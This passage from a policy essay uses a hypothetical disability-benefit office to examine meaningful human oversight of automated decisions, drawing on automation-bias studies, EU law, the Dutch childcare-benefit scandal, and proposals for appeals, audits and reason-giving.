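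A system can meet either condition without the other. Suppose the head of the benefit office learns about the specialists' letters, keeps the system running while the supplier repairs it, and accepts that claimants may blame her. Tracing holds because she understands the fault and answers for it, but tracking fails until the repair. The repaired system meets the tracking condition because it weighs the right evidence and changes its answer when the evidence changes. Then the head retires, and her successor approves whatever the system produces without knowing how it works. The supplier's engineers know how it works but think that refusals are the office's business. Tracing now fails, even though the decisions are better.

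Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. The reasons a system tracks may be those of the legislators who wrote the rule, and the person who understands the system may have done her work months earlier. The two conditions are a minimum, because a decision can be under human control and still be bad. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war is guilty because she is in control of it. If the office reserves refusals for officials because it owes each claimant someone who will answer for the decision, the official herself needs the understanding that tracing requires, including an understanding of that claimant's case.

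### Blame without control

When nobody meets the tracing condition, people still look for someone to blame, and they tend to pick whoever was closest. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases where a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver.

In 1979 a valve jammed open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank. That tank stayed full, so they shut off pumps they should have left running, and part of the core melted. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The operators did make mistakes,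 but other people had designed the control room, and managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began.

Elish also mentions the safety driver of a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been looking at her phone, so she was partly to blame. But people are bad at watching a machine for hours when they hardly ever have to step in, as her job required.

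An office can look for crumple zones, people who would take the blame for errors they had little power to prevent, by listing who could prevent each kind of error and whom it would discipline for it. If a reviewer's name is on every refusal while other people set her quota, design the summaries and choose the system, she is mostly there to take the blame. The people who make those choices should have to sign for them.

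### Following bad advice

Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

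*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment in which 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions before seeing an AI system's answers with sources. They could then change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

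The system was wrong in 48 cases where the doctor had been right, and the doctor kept the right answer in 31 of them. In nearly all the other cases, a source seems to have persuaded the doctor to switch. Doctors who thought a source supported the wrong answer kept their own in 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. These numbers are small, and the doctors rated the sources themselves, so something else about those questions may have misled them. Still, an official who reads a recommendation with a line from the medical report beside it is in much the same position.

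The doctors' results also suggest how hard it is to improve on a good system. They accepted correct advice in 64% of the cases where they had been wrong, and rejected wrong advice in 65% of those where they had been right. Benefit officials who behaved like these doctors would accept the correction on about 514 of the 800 claims that only officials get wrong, and keep their own correct answer on about 258 of the 400 that only the system gets wrong. Including the 400 claims that both get wrong, they would make roughly 830 mistakes, far fewer than the 1,200 they make alone but slightly more than the system's 800. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) cites a 2024 synthesis of experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which similarly found that, on average, people working with AI did not outperform whichever of the two was better alone.

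Reviewers also reject good advice. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for food stamps. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions, and 94 of them saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers set the chatbot's accuracy, which ranged from 53% to 100%. Caseworkers without suggestions got 49% right. Those with a chatbot that was at least 96% accurate got 76%, which was much better but still about 20 points less than they would have got by copying every suggestion. On the hardest questions, caseworkers with a perfect chatbot got 65% right, compared with 22% for those without suggestions.

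A wrong suggestion cut caseworkers' accuracy by two-thirds on the easiest questions, where they were most accurate without suggestions. Caseworkers also followed correct suggestions too rarely, so a general warning to be sceptical could have helped them reject wrong suggestions but made them ignore even more correct ones.

Some studies find much less automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine that found it and four that did not. Several of the nine used paid online workers on subjects they knew nothing about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, and the effect was much weaker among experts doing their usual kind of work. In a randomised trial with lung pathologists, described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), accuracy fell after AI advice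 in only 0.6% of observations, though these included cases in which the advice was right and so could not have misled anyone. Field trials deserve extra weight because, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work in this field is either conceptual or relies on controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks.

### Reviewers with something to add

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a field trial in an American child-protection agency, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly selected families, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the authorities were to remove the child from home within two years. Its use was optional, but the teams looked at it in at least 73% of decisions.

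Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury than children whose teams did not, although teams with the score investigated no more families overall. The teams did not always follow the score. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better than the score would have done alone, but this estimate relies on modelling because the agency could not lawfully test it.

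It probably helped that the team had the caller's account of what was happening now, while the score came from the family's past records, and that the team had to talk each case through before deciding. An official who works alone from the same records as the system has neither advantage. The office could give her both by having her phone the claimant and discuss difficult files with a colleague, but that takes time.

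### Too many files

ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had spent an average of 1.2 seconds signing each denial that a computer had prepared. Nobody can judge a claim in that time. Cigna disputed the report.

Suppose the benefit office has four reviewers, each with 1,500 hours a year for the work. In those 6,000 hours, they can spend 36 minutes on each claim if they review all 10,000, or two hours if they review only the 3,000 that the system proposes to refuse. A reviewer can read a file in 36 minutes, and with two hours she can also phone the claimant, hear about the day in bed and write down her reasons. Giving every claim two hours would take 20,000 hours, or 14 reviewers.

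Even two hours may achieve little if the reviewer starts from the recommendation. Of the 3,000 proposed refusals, 240 are wrong. If the reviewers overturn 30 refusals in a year, at least 210 wrong ones stand, and more if some of the 30 were correct. Officials who decided the same claims from scratch would let only 120 wrong refusals stand.

However, those officials would make 360 mistakes in all, most of them wrongful payments, while reviewers who nearly always agree with the system might make only 210. A manager who counted all errors equally would prefer the reviewers who rarely object. The office needs reviewers to overturn the right files, which they won't necessarily do by overturning more of them.

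*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a study of six American systems, judges whether oversight is only nominal by how often reviewers reject recommendations. In the benefit office that rate would be 1%, which could mean that oversight is nominal or that careful reviewers are checking a nearly perfect system. The office cannot tell which, because it knows that its reviewers overturned 30 refusals but not that 240 were wrong.

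Planting errors is one way to tell the difference. The office takes old files that the expert panel has already settled, attaches a wrong refusal to each and mixes them in with the reviewers' ordinary work, making sure no letter goes out. These reviewers, who catch one error in eight, would find about five in forty. The office should repeat the exercise, because habits change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Stevenson in which judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back.

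### Records that someone else has prepared

Reviewers could be good at catching planted errors and still miss a mistake that the file conceals. Smith's warning about systems that prepare the record is about this kind of mistake. Hill describes one way it can happen, "qualification attrition", in which caveats disappear as a document passes from one stage to the next.

Suppose a doctor writes that a claimant "managed 50 metres indoors, on what she called a good day". A summary shortens this to "can walk 50 metres", and the recommendation then says "does not meet the mobility test". Nobody has made an obvious error, but the official who signs the refusal cannot see that the walk was indoors and on a good day, details that would have made the official hesitate. Hill uses the term "formation–authorisation gap" for the difference between the grounds a decision needs and the grounds its authoriser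 can see. Even a one-line summary could have avoided the problem here by keeping "indoors, good day". Hill's paper is theoretical, so it does not establish how often this happens.

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, makes a stronger claim about war, arguing that human judgment has little effect in the part of the process where an AI agent has taken over both the initiative and the interpretation. For example, a commander might ask an agent which of several trucks is carrying a hostage. The agent chooses which sensors to redirect and which of several conflicting reports to rely on, then presents its answer. Commanders have always depended on analysts for similar work, but they can ask an analyst what she left out and hold her accountable for it. If the agent recorded what it discarded, commanders would regain some of this ability to check, provided that somebody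 had time to read the record.

The choice of criteria can also go unreviewed. In *The Decision No One Authored*, Walton (2026) imagines a recruiter who may reject anyone on an AI system's shortlist but has never considered how the system defines a "high performer". She can change every decision without having judged the definition they all depend on. In the benefit office, whoever decides what "reliably" means should also check that the system's questions follow from that meaning.

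There is little direct evidence so far that prepared records mislead people. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which patients used a chatbot before they saw a specialist. The researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments, and could hardly tell those doctors' notes from the notes of doctors whose patients had not used it. That is reassuring, but the specialists also met their patients and could ask their own questions, which an official with only a file cannot do.

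In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a system that suggests points for examiners of unemployment claims in Colorado to follow up, then drafts questions to the claimant and the employer, which the examiner can edit or delete. In a randomised trial on old cases, examiners without the system worked just as well and just as fast as those with it. Yet examiners liked it, and the results were much better than the agency's past record. An agency that relied only on staff opinion or a comparison with past results would have bought a system that added nothing measurable.

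The system may have reduced the differences between examiners. A claimant benefits from that if her result no longer depends on who opens her file. But if every examiner starts from the same suggestions, they may all fail to ask a question the system never suggests. To guard against this, the office can show examiners the claimant's own statement before any summary, and have someone compare a sample of summaries with the complete files.

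### Adopting an analysis

Legal Theory Blog reports that Smith would require a judge to adopt a machine's analysis, not merely sign it. Judges have long signed opinions drafted by law clerks, and sometimes findings drafted by the winning side's lawyers. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the US Supreme Court criticised judges who copy such findings word for word, but still treated the copied findings as the judge's own. A signature can therefore be legally sufficient even when the judge has not adopted the analysis as Smith would require.

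A reasonable test of adoption is whether the official can, with the machine's text out of sight, explain in her own words why this claimant does not qualify and name something that would have changed her mind. She should also have checked the deciding facts against the original documents. She does not have to redo the whole analysis, or the system would save her no time. But if she can say only that the system is usually right, she has deferred to it. Deferring may be rational, but it gives the claimant no reason based on the claimant's own case.

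If the official studies the system's analysis and still disagrees, it is rational for her to defer, because the system is more likely to be right. But she cannot honestly adopt reasoning that she thinks is mistaken.

The best solution is probably to treat disagreement between an official and the system as a sign that the file is difficult. The office could send the file to a second official, who would read both sets of reasons without knowing which came from the system. On the figures used so far, officials who decided the 3,000 proposed refusals for themselves would disagree with the system on 360. At two hours each, the second reviews would take 720 hours, or about half of one reviewer's working year.

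Disagreements will be easier to find if officials write down a provisional answer before they see the recommendation. Chanda and colleagues had doctors do this, and some still abandoned correct answers. A second reader makes it more likely that a correct first answer is kept.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation might try to avoid it by adding a human reviewer at the end. Under guidance that European data-protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a token gesture is not enough, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. An organisation that automates a decision on the basis of a contract or the affected person's consent must let that person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

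In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no way to get the score explained, since the lender could not explain it and the agency would not have to.

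By the same reasoning, if reviewers in the benefit office accept 99% of proposed refusals, a claimant could argue that the system's recommendation was the real decision. To show otherwise, the office would need better evidence than a signature, such as the reviewer's notes and her results on test cases with planted errors.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is about design. Developers of high-risk systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, must build them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to:

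- understand the system's capacities and limits, and interpret its output correctly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it.

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as welfare, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already under EU safety law. A European benefit office therefore has about a year to prepare, though the GDPR already applies to it.

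Article 14 gives overseers the means to catch errors but does not require them to catch any particular share. Awareness of automation bias may not help much, since a reviewer who knows about it may still have forty files to clear. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight primarily as an organisational problem. Its principles include training with cases known to be wrong, information about the system's confidence and limits at the moment of decision, and a guarantee that an official's career will not suffer if overriding the system slows her down. The benefit office's rule that only officials who disagree with the system must write a memo violates the last principle.

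### Withdrawing review in stages

An office that comes to trust its system will want to review less. Utah began a pilot in October 2026 with reductions in review planned from the start, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). An AI from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

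For the first 100 patients, the physician can stop a bad prescription before anyone uses it. For the next 400, she can only correct one afterward. Once she reviews only a sample, she never sees most patients' prescriptions.

The early stages are too short to reveal rare errors. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 200, there would be a 61% chance of no such mistake among the first 100 patients, and an 8% chance of none among the first 500. After a hundred good prescriptions in a row, the physician might also come to expect good ones, much as Dratsch's radiologists came to trust suggestions after seeing ten correct ones. An office that copied the design could plant errors at every stage, and reduce review only if its reviewers were still catching them.

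Utah limits harm by letting the AI choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which a patient can usually stop using. Similar stages would work well for claims the benefit office pays but poorly for those it refuses, because after the first stage each refusal would take effect before any official had considered it. Once officials checked only a sample, most refused claimants would have to appeal to get a person to look at their claims.

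## Giving the people decided about reasons, a hearing and a remedy

If the benefit office lets its system refuse claims on its own, it will send 3,000 refusals a year, 240 of them wrong. Even if refused claimants have no right to a human decision, the office owes them notice that a machine decided, reasons they can use, a chance to be heard, correction of mistakes, and a named office that must answer them.

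### Duties of consideration

People often object to automated systems because they are opaque, meaning nobody can tell how they reach their outputs. It is harder to explain why opacity matters if the outputs are usually right. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using an opaque system can breach those duties.

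Some of these duties concern evidence. An office should not ignore relevant evidence it already has, or use evidence that is morally wrong to use, such as a claimant's ethnicity. If the office doesn't know that its system checks mainly for a specialist's letter, it cannot tell that the system is ignoring what the family doctor wrote.

Other, practical duties concern what the office does with the evidence. Suppose the system estimates each claimant's chance of qualifying and pays everyone above 50%. That rule treats wrongful refusals and wrongful payments as equally bad. If a wrongful refusal is three times as bad, the office should pay anyone whose chance is above 25%, where the expected harms of refusing and paying are equal (0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1). A supplier could improve the estimates every year and leave the threshold at 50%. An office that never asked about the threshold would not have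 properly considered how refusals affect people, however good the estimates were.

Critics of transparency see a double standard, because officials are opaque too. An official may distrust a claimant for reasons she cannot identify and then write down better ones. But duties of consideration apply to her as well, and she breaches them if she skips the family doctor's letter. These duties don't obviously require a complete view of a system's inner workings, since tests can reveal much about which evidence it uses. Grant and colleagues call a breach "a weighty consideration" against using an opaque system, so the office can still weigh it against the 400 extra mistakes its officials would make.

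### The right to be an exception

A system that is right 92% of the time can still be wrong about a particular claimant through no fault of hers. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, argue that an institution should not presume an accurate rule suits the person it is deciding about. It should first take care to rule out that she is an exception, and take more care when a mistake would do more harm. If the risk of harm is high, it should start by presuming that she is one. They cite *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because a court must consider the individual offender and the circumstances of the offence before imposing one.

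Cen and Raghavan ask how much a rule accounts for the individual, how uncertain its output is, and how much harm a mistake would cause. The office's average error rate hides large differences in uncertainty. Suppose 2,000 of the refusals concern stable conditions, and 2% of these are wrong. The other 1,000 concern conditions that vary from day to day, and 20% of these are wrong. The office then makes 40 mistakes about stable conditions and 200 about variable ones, so a claimant with a variable condition has a much stronger case for individual attention.

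More data of the same kind may not help her. If the application form has no question about the day after a long walk, the system cannot distinguish someone who spends that day in bed from someone who goes shopping. Human officials rely on generalisations too, but their mistakes vary more. If one official misjudges a claimant, she may do better with another next year, whereas the same system may refuse her every time she applies.

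Nearly everyone is unusual in some way, so a strict presumption could stop the office from refusing anybody. Cen and Raghavan's standard is less strict and lets institutions keep using data-driven rules, but a person does not have to prove that the rule was wrong about her before she invokes the right. The standard requires diligence but leaves open how much is enough. The office could reasonably phone each of the 1,000 claimants with variable conditions before refusing them, and send the others a letter inviting new evidence.

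### Reasons a claimant can use

In 2015 an accident left Mikhail Arroyo unable to speak, walk or care for himself. His mother, Carmen, wanted him to live with her, so the manager of her apartment complex had a company called CoreLogic screen him. Rubel, Castro and Pham recount in *What We Informationally Owe Each Other* that CoreLogic's automated report indicated he had a disqualifying criminal record but gave no date, charge or outcome. The manager turned him down without knowing any of these details, although Arroyo had never been convicted of a crime.

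Carmen Arroyo did not know what she had to disprove, whereas Catherine Taylor, whom the Red Cross turned down for a job after a similar check, at least knew it was a drug charge. Rubel and colleagues argue that people need information both to act effectively and to understand their own situation. The second need remains when there is nothing left to do, so the office owes reasons even to a claimant who would certainly lose an appeal.

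*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) adds that opacity can hide how people could affect a decision, even if the system is reliable. A useful reason should show people how they could do so. In *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues distinguish several things people may want beyond transparency. A counterfactual describes the conditions that would have changed the decision. Contestability is the ability to challenge the decision. Recourse is the ability to correct bad data, or to learn how to get a different result in future.

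A letter telling the claimant that she "does not meet the mobility test" provides none of these. A better letter would explain that the system found she could walk 50 metres reliably because a doctor watched her do it indoors on 3 March. It would add that evidence of how she was the next day could change the result, and tell her where to send it. She could then see that nobody had asked about that next day, which she spent in bed.

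The stated reason also has to be the one that produced the decision. A language model can write a persuasive letter for a refusal that another system made on different grounds. To check, the office can change the fact that the letter cites in a copy of the file and run the system again. If the system still refuses the claim, the letter was misleading or incomplete. Checks like this also help the office. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that disclosure gives organisations a reason to understand and validate their own systems.

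### Whether a machine can give a hearing

The legal theorist Lon Fuller held that adjudication lets the affected person take part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) point out that, on this view, a machine that cannot respond to reasons cannot adjudicate. They had reason at the time to doubt that machines could do so, because in one earlier test, adding ungrammatical distracting text to a passage cut some programs' reading accuracy from over 75% to 7%.

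Language models have since become far better at following an argument. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o, an older model, a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not. The judges had shown the opposite pattern. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. That is evidence of consistency, but a model could also stay close to the average by ignoring what made a defendant's case unusual.

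A better test of a hearing is whether the relevant things a person says can change the result. The office could rerun old claims with the claimant's statement, without it, and with a statement that contained only flattery. If the system responded to the day in bed and ignored the flattery, it would be taking account of what the claimant said in the way that matters most for accuracy. Unlike many officials, it could also ask her follow-up questions at midnight, in her own language, for as long as she wanted.

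A machine would still lack the standing to concede that the 50-metre rule is itself unfair, so someone who argues this needs to reach a person with authority over the rule. Woodruff and colleagues held workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States, who mostly saw AI as applying rigid criteria. Participants felt the absence of what the researchers call negotiability, the ability to go beyond formal criteria and work around the system. Negotiability may, however, favour people who speak well. The office could let a machine conduct the first hearing and reverse its own refusals, provided that disputes about the rule go to a named official and the official's answers apply to everyone in the same position.

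### How people experience machine decisions

*"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"* (2018), by Reuben Binns and colleagues, takes its title from a participant's remark. In a laboratory study and two online experiments, the researchers showed people hypothetical automated decisions, such as decisions about loans, with different styles of explanation. Participants worried about arbitrariness, indignity and being judged by generalisations from other people. The style of explanation affected how just the decisions seemed mainly when participants could compare several styles, so the researchers doubted that any one style was best.

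Chen and colleagues measured more directly how much less fair people find a machine judge than a human one. Their first experiment had 1,710 American participants and their second had 5,086. Participants read about a man who lost his case, such as an application for bail, before either a judge or an algorithm. Both were described as highly accurate. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.466 points less fair than the judge's in the first experiment and 0.578 points less fair in the second.

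A hearing and a decision whose reasoning people could follow each raised ratings by about 0.3 points. An algorithm that offered both rated about as well as a judge who offered neither. Both raised ratings for judges too, so a judge who offered both would still be ahead. In the second experiment, beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29.3% of the gap between judge and algorithm, beliefs about thoroughness for 27.3%, and the sense that the man had a voice for only 2%. Those shares depend on assumptions that the researchers could not test. If the shares are roughly right, the gap should shrink as people learn how accurate machines have become.

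*AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), an experiment with 264 people, again found that participants rated AI judges as less fair than human judges. They rated decisions made by a human and an AI together about as fair as human ones. *Bridging the human-automation fairness gap*, by Henning and Langenbach, tested three kinds of public decision with 4,250 participants and found that giving reasons made both human and automated decisions seem fairer.

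Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested whether accuracy could replace procedure. They asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose eight times between two hiring systems whose features varied at random. The table shows how much each change raised the chance that people chose a system.

| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
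|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| A human takes part in deciding | 27.2 |
| A human looks again after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

Applicants valued an appeal about equally at every error rate. If they wanted it only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more when mistakes were common. Wang and colleagues take this as consistent with people valuing procedure partly for its own sake, though applicants may also have doubted that appeals to a bad system would work. The choices were hypothetical, and the researchers presented appeals as costing nothing. Job seekers can also apply elsewhere, while benefit claimants cannot. Still, the result is a warning to any office that plans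 to abolish appeals once its system is accurate enough.

### Feeling respected and being respected

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants, comparing decisions by a human, by an algorithm, and by a human who consulted an algorithm but kept the final say. Most worryingly, adding the human eliminated the fairness gap even when the human barely scrutinised the recommendation. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed process look legitimate. The benefit office could therefore improve its ratings without helping claimants, by hiring someone to approve the algorithm's recommendations unchecked.

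This is a problem for any institution that measures respect by asking people how they feel. The Felt Respect for Dignity measure, which Tom Wein and colleagues published in 2022, uses five survey items to measure whether a person felt that others respected her dignity. Lamberton and colleagues cite it as evidence that researchers can validly measure such experiences in the global South as well as in the West. They illustrate how intention and experience can differ with the example of a firm that copies features people liked in one market into another, where customers find them inattentive.

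How claimants feel they were treated matters in itself. A claimant who leaves an assessment feeling like a suspect has suffered something even if the office pays her. But high scores for respectful treatment can hide mistakes, because people who believe a procedure was fair are more likely to accept its result. A wrongly refused claimant who felt well treated may be less likely to appeal, so the office should not be reassured if such claimants feel as respected as everyone else. It should compare the scores with things claimants cannot see, such as how often a complaint reached someone who could change the decision.

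### The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal

The Netherlands pays parents an income-based childcare allowance in advance. From 2013, the tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials checked the riskiest by hand. The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials received no information about why an applicant had scored high. Other families came under suspicion because of the childcare agency they used.

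The model helped select families, but a harsh rule caused much of the harm. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost, and the tax authority treated the allowance as all or nothing. A mother who had received €10,000 but could not prove that she had paid her €500 share might have to return all of it. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which shut them out of ordinary repayment plans. Families fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes.

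Complaints failed for several reasons. The tax authority asked parents for more documents without telling them what was missing, took far too long to handle their objections, and withheld relevant papers from them and from the courts. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation, but could not order it. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Until then, a parent could get a hearing before human judges and still lose because the judges read the law as allowing no exceptions.

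A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. It offered recognised victims at least €30,000 each, with more for those with larger losses, and cancelled many of their debts. Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000. By 2025 nearly 70,000 had applied for redress, and the government had recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Many waited years for full compensation, partly because they had to document their losses to the state that had disbelieved them.

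People took part at every stage, so merely adding another person to the process would not have prevented the scandal. A duty to tell parents exactly what was missing would have helped some of them. Others needed an office that could suspend repayment and a rule that allowed for small mistakes.

### Appeals and audits

If a quarter of the benefit office's 240 wrongly refused claimants appeal successfully, the office corrects 60 mistakes and 180 remain. It may also underestimate its error rate, because 60 successful appeals out of 3,000 refusals can look like a rate of 2% when the real rate is 8%. The people who appeal may not be those with the most to lose. In recent years, claimants have won well over half of the disability-benefit appeals heard by British tribunals, but only a small minority of claimants get that far.

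In a random audit, officials pick refusals by lot and decide them again, whether or not anyone has complained. Suppose they always reach the right answer. To correct 60 mistakes, they would have to audit a quarter of all refusals, or 750 files, which would take 1,500 hours at two hours each. If 150 people appealed and this corrected the same number of mistakes, hearing them would take 300 hours. Appeals would therefore take a fifth of the time per correction, because people who know that the office is wrong choose to appeal.

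Audits are better at finding patterns. A random sample of 300 refusals would contain about 100 that concern variable conditions. About 20 of those would be wrong, compared with 4 of the 200 that concern stable conditions. The office would learn that its error rate was about 8%, give or take three points, and that most of the mistakes concerned variable conditions. It could then reopen the other 900 refusals of that kind and correct another 180 mistakes, without waiting for anyone to write in.

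| Method | Files reviewed | Hours | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals alone | 150 | 300 | 60 | 180 |
| Random audit of a quarter of refusals | 750 | 1,500 | 60 | 180 |
| Random audit of 300 refusals, then reopening the other 900 that concern variable conditions | 1,200 | 2,400 | 204 | 36 |

The office still needs appeals, because an auditor who reads only the file won't learn what is missing from it, such as the day in bed that the claimant knows about. Auditors should phone claimants, and the office should treat a cluster of similar appeals as a reason to start an audit.

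### An office that has to answer

*Legibility, answerability, and refusal* (Lubin and Beny, 2026) proposes practical tests for whether people can answer back to an automated system. People should be able to understand the explanation and reach a person who can change the outcome, and the institution should measure how long challenges take to resolve. Access to an ombudsperson who cannot change the outcome, which is what the Dutch parents had in 2017, does not count. Lubin and Beny also want people to be able to refuse an automated system without losing their place in ordinary life. In the benefit office, someone who will not talk to the machine should be able to speak to an official without waiting five months longer for her money.

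The refusal letter should therefore name the official responsible for that group of decisions and give a phone number that reaches her staff. The staff need the power to restart payments on the day they find a mistake, and to keep existing payments going during an appeal if stopping them could make someone lose her home. Each year the office should publish how long challenges took and how many changed the result. It should send every correction to anyone who received the wrong record. After the first company, Catherine Taylor found at least ten more with inaccurate reports about her, and one had a policy of never changing its records.

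## Keeping people able to judge

Every check on the benefit office's system depends on people who can judge a claim. Officials decide the reserved refusals, auditors redo a sample of the rest, and a tribunal hears appeals. The system's error rate also depends on the expert panel, whose members gained their experience by deciding claims. If officials stop deciding claims, then in twenty years the office may have nobody to put on the panel. It could still publish an error rate, but it would have no independent way to check it.

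### Moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor describes how people could lose moral skills in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). She borrows the idea of deskilling from Harry Braverman, who argued in 1974 that automation had devalued machinists' craft knowledge. Like Aristotle, Vallor holds that people learn to act justly or honestly much as they learn a craft, through repeated practice in situations that call for it. A technology that removes those situations can leave people without the skill, even if they care about justice as much as ever.

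One of her examples is automated weapons, which could leave soldiers with less practice in deciding when force is justified. Another is robots that care for old or sick people, since relatives who hand over that care may never become good at it. She thinks technology could also improve moral skills, but she doubts that markets will push it in that direction.

In the benefit office, moral skill includes noticing from a pause on the phone that a claimant is too embarrassed to say she cannot wash herself, refusing a claim honestly without humiliating the claimant, and recognising when a rule does unintended harm. An official improves at these things by doing them, and sometimes by learning from a tribunal that she misread someone. She doesn't get that practice by confirming recommendations.

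Vallor treats moral skill as necessary for good character but not sufficient. A con artist can also tell what a pause on the phone means, and uses that skill to deceive people. Practice won't make a callous official kind, but without it even a kind one may miss what a claimant is trying to say.

### From delegation to moral abdication

Using a machine does not always take away practice at judging. *What does "delegation" mean in LLM use* (Mühlhoff, 2026) classifies uses of large language models by how much judgment a person delegates and how much control she keeps over the knowledge that the result rests on (epistemic control). The table applies these two dimensions to an official at the benefit office.

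| What the official does | Judgment she delegates | Control she keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Writes her own reasons for a refusal and has the model correct the spelling | Almost none | Nearly full, since she has read the file |
| Decides the claim herself, but relies on the model's account of the regulations without checking it | Little | Little |
| Asks for a recommendation, tests it against the file and can defend the result | A good deal | Most of it |
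| Asks whether the claimant qualifies and pastes the answer into a letter | Nearly all | Almost none |

Mühlhoff argues that using a model is defensible only while it remains a tool. The person using it must control the underlying knowledge, judge independently, and be able to justify the decision and take responsibility for it. An official who pastes in the model's answer meets none of these conditions, and delegation without them risks becoming moral abdication.

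Two of these uses can look identical to an outsider because both produce a reasoned letter with the official's name on it. Mühlhoff therefore examines the prompts people write. "List the dates of her hospital visits" delegates much less than "Does she qualify?" An office that kept its officials' prompts could see whether the officials were moving from the first kind of request to the second, though they might reasonably object if managers used the prompts to discipline them.

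A teacher writing in EdSurge describes building a tool that graded work and returned comments automatically. One student found a comment so encouraging that he redid the assignment and thanked the teacher, who had never seen the comment. It was accurate, but the student believed his teacher had judged his work. The teacher then switched off automatic return, and the tool now drafts comments for the teacher to review.

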